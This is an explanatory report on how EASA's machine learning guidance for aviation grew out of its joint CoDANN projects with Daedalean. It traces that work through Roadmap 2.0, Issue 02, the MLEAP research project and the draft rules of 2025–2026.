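In the spacing project, each flight can appear in several pairs of aircraft, so dividing the pairs at random could put the same flight in both the training and the test set. The developers kept the two sets independent by assigning whole days of traffic to one or the other. A developer of a landing camera faces a similar problem with successive images from a single approach.

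### Influence in both directions

EASA developed the Level 1 guidance alongside its second joint project with Daedalean. In December 2021 the agency said it had been working on the document for a year and a half, so the work began around June 2020. Its second contract with Daedalean is dated 30 June 2020.

Cima and colleagues write that "both activities benefited from each other". They say that Daedalean contributed the experience of people developing actual machine learning products, and that the draft also drew on other industry collaborations and EASA's internal work. On the page where it published their report, EASA acknowledged using "some findings from both CoDANN projects" in drafting the guidance.

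The renaming of two steps in the W is the clearest case of EASA influencing the joint report. EASA did not keep one of the new names everywhere, as its final guidance titles the relevant section "Inference model verification", the name CoDANN I had used.

Guillaume Soudain, who had led the first project for EASA, is a more direct link between the documents than any citation. He was one of six people at EASA who co-wrote CoDANN II, and he is the only named author of the Level 1 guidance, which lists him as senior software expert and AI project manager. He had therefore helped to develop many of the ideas that he later turned into objectives. Two colleagues who did not co-write CoDANN II, an air traffic expert and EASA's chief engineer, reviewed and approved his text.

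EASA credits CoDANN I to Daedalean alone in its reference list, although its own staff had also worked on the report. A citation of "Daedalean, 2020" therefore shows that an idea appears in the joint report, but not whether somebody at the company or at the agency thought of it. CoDANN II identifies Xavier Henriquel of EASA and Corentin Perret-Gentil of Daedalean as its principal authors, which suggests that the work was shared fairly evenly by then.

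### Daedalean's interest in the guidance

A company that helps shape guidance for its own products has a conflict of interest. It may steer the regulator towards methods it already uses, and it learns what the regulator wants before its competitors do.

EASA accepted this risk mainly because, as it had said in its roadmap, it lacked industry's practical knowledge of AI. In the guidance, EASA adds that it worked with industry on real use cases to keep the objectives practical for applicants. It also let everyone else respond during a ten-week public consultation that ended in June 2021. This safeguard is useful but incomplete, because people who comment on a finished draft usually have less influence than those who took part in the discussions behind it.

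Parts of the guidance suit Daedalean. The limited scope fits the company's products, and guarantees based on testing favour a developer that has already collected many flight images. But many other developers also train fixed models on labelled data, as EUROCONTROL's examples show, and a regulator would have good reason to start with the simplest case.

EASA was also stricter than Daedalean might have wished. Until the industry has more experience, it expects to restrict applications in which the machine learning part needs assurance at level A or B, the two most demanding levels. It also rules out lowering the level for items in that part, which designers can sometimes do by adding independent backups. EASA's own version of the landing camera can contribute to hazardous failures, for which the usual rules require level B. The restriction could therefore apply even to the display-only version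 of Daedalean's system, and an autonomous aircraft would be even harder to get approved.

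## The second roadmap, Level 2 guidance and draft rules, 2022 to 2026

EASA soon began using its Level 1 guidance in certification projects. In April 2022 it published a special condition on the trustworthiness of systems based on machine learning. A special condition sets extra requirements for a product whose technology existing rules do not cover. A year later, the first Level 1 applications were going through certification in general aviation, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), which does not name the applicants.

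### A wider roadmap

EASA published Roadmap 2.0 in May 2023, more than three years after a first version that it had meant to revise every year. The biggest change was a wider scope. Roadmap 1.0 had concentrated on machine learning, but EASA had since found that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to an older kind of AI. In that approach, people write down facts and rules, and the computer draws conclusions from them. The new roadmap covers machine learning, this older approach, statistical methods and mixtures of the three. EASA also warned that machine learning alone might not provide enough assurance at Level 2 and above, where the system makes decisions automatically.

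The joint reports with Daedalean covered only networks trained on labelled examples, so they now applied to a smaller part of EASA's programme. EASA wrote that the W-shaped process would need "further generalisation and extension" to suit the other approaches.

EASA still used four building blocks but rearranged them. Learning assurance, previously its own block, became part of a larger one called AI assurance. This block also covers data recording and the explanations that developers, auditors and accident investigators need. Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers moved to a new block on human factors. Trustworthiness analysis and safety risk mitigation remained separate blocks.

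EASA moved back several dates, mostly for the more automated systems.

| Step | Roadmap 1.0 | Roadmap 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First Level 2 guidance | 2022 | 2023 |
| First Level 3 guidance | 2024 | 2025 |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Final guidance for Level 3 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Industry forecast: first approvals of systems that assist pilots | 2025 | 2025 |
| Industry forecast: single-pilot airliners | 2030 | 2035 |
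| Industry forecast: autonomous airliners | From 2035 | 2050 or later |

The last row mattered most to Daedalean, which had set out to replace the human pilot. EASA judged that existing technology could not adapt or handle uncertainty as well as autonomous flight would require. It noted that the drone industry was pushing for full automation sooner.

Daedalean appears only in the reference list, as the author of CoDANN I, which EASA cites for a definition of convolutional networks. CoDANN II is not among the references. The glossary still has the odd sentence from Roadmap 1.0 saying that the document refers to networks suited to image data, which fits even less well now that the roadmap also covers rule-based systems. The joint reports covered several problems that EASA lists as unsolved, including generalisation guarantees, preserving a model's behaviour on the aircraft's computer and approving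 the special chips that large models need, but EASA cites neither report on these problems. In the trade press, AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* did mention Daedalean and Collins Aerospace as companies that had partnered with the agency on relevant research.

### The draft and final versions of Issue 02

EASA released a draft of Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in February 2023, three months before the roadmap. The draft already used the four rearranged blocks, so the roadmap adopted a structure that EASA had first worked out in its guidance. EASA published the final version of Issue 02 in March 2024.

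The draft had 240 pages and the final version 283, compared with 174 for Issue 01. The section on learning assurance grew from about 26 pages in the draft to 38 in the final version. Guillaume Soudain, who had led the first joint project, was the only named author, as he had been for Issue 01.

Daedalean's landing camera remained the first use case, and its description grew from seven pages in Issue 01 to about fourteen in both versions of Issue 02. In the draft, EASA called the example "derived from the CoDANN report use case". The final version credited the company more clearly, with the label "IPC CoDANN with Daedalean AG", and added an automatic taxiing system from a partnership with Boeing. Both versions also include examples from aircraft maintenance and air traffic management.

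Neither version includes the traffic detection system among its use cases, although Cima and colleagues had expected EASA to add it. Confidentiality may be the reason, since the partners had also removed parts of their analysis of that system from the public report. EASA remains interested in the application. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual traffic detection in an overview of uses of AI in aviation, but names no company and gives no details.

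The objectives that EASA had based on CoDANN I survived with some renumbering. In slides for a conference that July, EASA (2024) listed several of them:

- LM-04 still asks for quantifiable generalisation guarantees.
- LM-11 still asks for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is.
- LM-12 and LM-13 now treat the trained model's stability and its robustness in adverse conditions as separate matters. Issue 01 had a single objective on robustness.
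- LM-14 asks applicants to verify the anticipated bounds on the test set, as LM-13 did in Issue 01. The old difficulty with bounds calculated from the test set itself therefore remains.
- DM-08 calls for a final check that both the data and the stated operating conditions are appropriate.

EASA also updated the W-shaped process but kept the sequence from CoDANN I. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, reproduces a diagram from the revised framework in which a dashed line separates the system from its AI component. Ordinary development assurance applies above the line and learning assurance below it. The steps that *MLEAP* names include "inference model verification and integration" and "independent data and learning verification", the two titles that CoDANN II had taken from EASA's draft of April 2021.

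### Humans and AI working together

At Level 2, the system can make decisions and act on them while a human oversees it. EASA divides this level into cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B). In cooperation, the system helps the human reach the human's goal and keeps to an agreed division of tasks. In collaboration, the two work towards a shared goal, need a common understanding of the situation and can change the division of tasks as they work. A system that taxis the aircraft along a route chosen by the pilot would be cooperating. A system that discussed with the pilot where to divert after an engine failure and took over some of the work would be collaborating.

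The human factors chapter has sections on explanations during operation, teaming, interface style, human error and system failure. EASA expanded the teaming section from about three pages in the draft to eight in the final version, and illustrated it with an imagined pilot assistant called Proxima.

Little of this is likely to come from the joint reports. Those projects considered the human mainly in the safety assessment, to judge how severe a failure would be with or without a pilot watching. The closest resemblance is in explainability. CoDANN II had distinguished between the explanations pilots need and those accident investigators need, and EASA now put explanations for these two groups into separate blocks. But Issue 01 had cited the French research group DEEL on the explanations that different users need, so DEEL is at least as plausible a source.

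### Testing the borrowed ideas

In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a study of camera-based landing guidance that it had carried out with Daedalean. They examined whether a developer who followed the W-shaped process would get the assurance it was meant to provide. The study involved a second regulator, but it was not an independent test of the process, because Daedalean had helped to design the process and was applying it to its own kind of product.

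The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) was less closely connected to Daedalean. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union's research programme. Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus, carried it out with the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a software company that checks the reliability of AI systems. EASA's technical lead was Xavier Henriquel, one of CoDANN II's two principal authors. EASA described the project as a search for practical ways to meet the hardest learning assurance objectives.

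The researchers used three aviation examples: a system that transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, one that looked for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The makers of ACAS Xu had specified it as large tables of correct manoeuvres, which a neural network can replace.

#### Complete and representative data

Belkacem and colleagues reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. They identified over fifteen factors that influence the answer, such as how developers define the operating conditions. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all required careful expert interpretation. They concluded that no single method was enough. Methods for classification systems were reasonably well developed, but those for systems such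 as speech transcription were much less so.

They also found that developers can't measure how completely a dataset covers a phenomenon unless they already know its full extent and distribution, but developers often collect data because they lack that knowledge.

EASA's two requirements for data also conflict, because developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for a model to learn them. Suppose there is fog on one landing approach in 1,000, and a landing camera's network fails on 20% of foggy images and 0.1% of others. If the dataset has the true proportion of fog, the network fails on about 0.12% of images, and the fog problem is easy to miss. If developers raise the share of fog to 10% to study the problem, the failure rate rises to about 2.1%, which no longer describes normal operation. They can correct for this by weighting the results, but only if they know how common fog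 is. Belkacem and colleagues recommend that developers document and justify the trade-off they make.

#### Generalisation guarantees

For the second task, the researchers updated a chart from CoDANN I that classified the known kinds of generalisation bound. They then tried some of these bounds on small practice problems and on the aviation examples.

For networks of moderate size, some of the bounds were precise enough to give developers more confidence that performance on the test data would hold on new data. The results for deep networks were inconclusive. Some measures of model complexity were misleading, since models that scored worse on them generalised better.

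This supports the reservation in CoDANN I that bounds based on complexity are often too loose for large models. It is also a problem for EASA, which had kept LM-04 in its guidance although nobody had a dependable way to meet it for the large image networks that interest companies like Daedalean. Belkacem and colleagues advise applicants to add other evidence, including simulations, close study of the remaining errors and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, a model gives a range of answers instead of a single one, and developers use separate data to set the range so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The method still depends on the new data resembling the old.

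They add that an average such as 95% accuracy means little until developers know where the other 5%, the errors, occur. CoDANN II had made much the same point about errors that cluster in certain scenes.

#### Stability and robustness

The third task compared mathematical proof, testing on data, and practical trials that rely on human judgement. The researchers summarised what they expected each method to be good for.

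| Question | Testing on data | Mathematical proof | Practical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training on slightly different data produce a similar model? | Suitable | Not suitable | Not suitable |
| Is the trained model stable? | Suitable | Suitable | Possible, with limited confidence |
| How does the model handle rare combinations of conditions? | Suitable | Useful alongside testing | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios |
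| Can the system end up in a certain state, such as a collision? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |

Proofs give stronger results than tests because they cover every input within a stated range, but for most networks that range has to be small. Engineers might prove that no slight change in brightness will alter the output for one runway image. They would need a new proof for the next image, and the first would not show how the network handles a runway missing from its training data. Belkacem and colleagues therefore recommend combining the methods.

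### Objectives without methods

Engineers who have tried to apply the guidance complain that EASA demands evidence without showing how to produce it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls it "a significant engineering hurdle" to prove that data and tests cover the whole ODD when many conditions vary at once. EASA had already conceded that its suggested method, dividing the conditions into boxes, may not scale.

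*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can prove a network correct on every possible input. This is stricter than EASA's position. In Issue 01 the agency accepted guarantees calculated from a large test set, and aviation rules generally limit how often a system may fail instead of requiring it to be right every time. The paper points to Reluplex, a program that proved ten safety properties of early ACAS Xu networks. But those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, while the landing camera's network takes 786,432.

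EASA has reasons to leave the choice open. Methods are changing quickly, and a regulation that prescribed one could soon be out of date. But applicants may spend years collecting evidence before they learn whether the agency will accept it. This is hardest for small companies, unless they have a partnership that lets them ask early.

EASA planned to fill the gap with results from MLEAP, experience from certification projects and an industry standard. MLEAP has partly filled it with a guide to choosing methods for checking data, a list of common mistakes and a six-step procedure that follows the W from the first check of the data to changes after deployment. The MLEAP team describes the guide as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and EASA is not bound by the project's findings. MLEAP's final report came out in May 2024, two months after the final Issue 02. The German Aerospace Center has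 since proposed a more detailed procedure for defining operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* reports that when the center's researchers tried it on a collision avoidance network, they got a more finely specified ODD than others had produced for the same application.

The industry standard has taken longer. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE is writing it. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

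### The appendix on graphics processors

In January 2024 Daedalean released the appendix to CoDANN II that the partners had kept confidential since 2021. EASA says on its page for the report that the appendix examines whether graphics processors used for AI could comply with two existing documents, AMC 20-152A on electronic hardware and AMC 20-193 on multicore processors.

The second document is a particular obstacle. It requires developers to identify where cores that share memory can delay one another, and to show that they can control these delays, because a warning about nearby traffic is useless if it arrives too late. This is harder with a graphics processor, which has far more cores than an ordinary chip and whose maker may not disclose how they share resources.

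EASA had listed the approval of such hardware as an open problem in Roadmap 2.0, eight months before the release. By publishing the appendix, Daedalean gave competitors access to an analysis that only the company and EASA had been able to use for almost three years.

### From guidance to draft rules

With the final Issue 02, EASA moved from exploring the subject to writing rules. In its roadmap, it had proposed common requirements for all of aviation, followed by adaptations for each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that the work "will be based on" Issue 02. This is the firmest link between the joint reports and future regulation, since it commits EASA to start from a text whose learning assurance section was developed from CoDANN I.

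After the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, EASA's work also had to account for the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems in aviation's own rules. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It also reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) gave February 2026 as the end of the consultation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such requirements for individual fields.

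EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, about a year later than Roadmap 2.0 had foreseen. It is the last issue planned under that roadmap. The draft, open for comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent, and to further techniques (EASA, 2026). One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Such a system does not need a fixed set of labelled examples, so developers cannot follow the data steps of the original W unchanged.

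Learning assurance appears to remain in both the NPA and the draft of Issue 03. The NPA covers AI assurance, which has included learning assurance since Roadmap 2.0. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay about the draft of Issue 03, presents learning assurance and the W as central to EASA's approach, though the essay is weaker evidence than the draft itself. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still put AI assurance first among its themes. It advised regulators to ask how applicants had chosen and labelled their data and how they had verified that the model generalises. CoDANN I set out to answer the same questions, but the paper mentions neither Daedalean nor the joint reports.

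### Daedalean after the joint projects

Daedalean remained a start-up while EASA turned the guidance into draft rules. In 2025 Destinus, a European defence company, agreed to buy Daedalean. EASA does not certify military aircraft, so the civil rules that Daedalean helped prepare may matter less to its future business than they did in 2019.

Neither Roadmap 2.0 nor EASA's September 2026 account of its work mentions an approved Daedalean system. The company's clearest achievement in certification so far is helping to develop the method, and other applicants may be the first to use it successfully.
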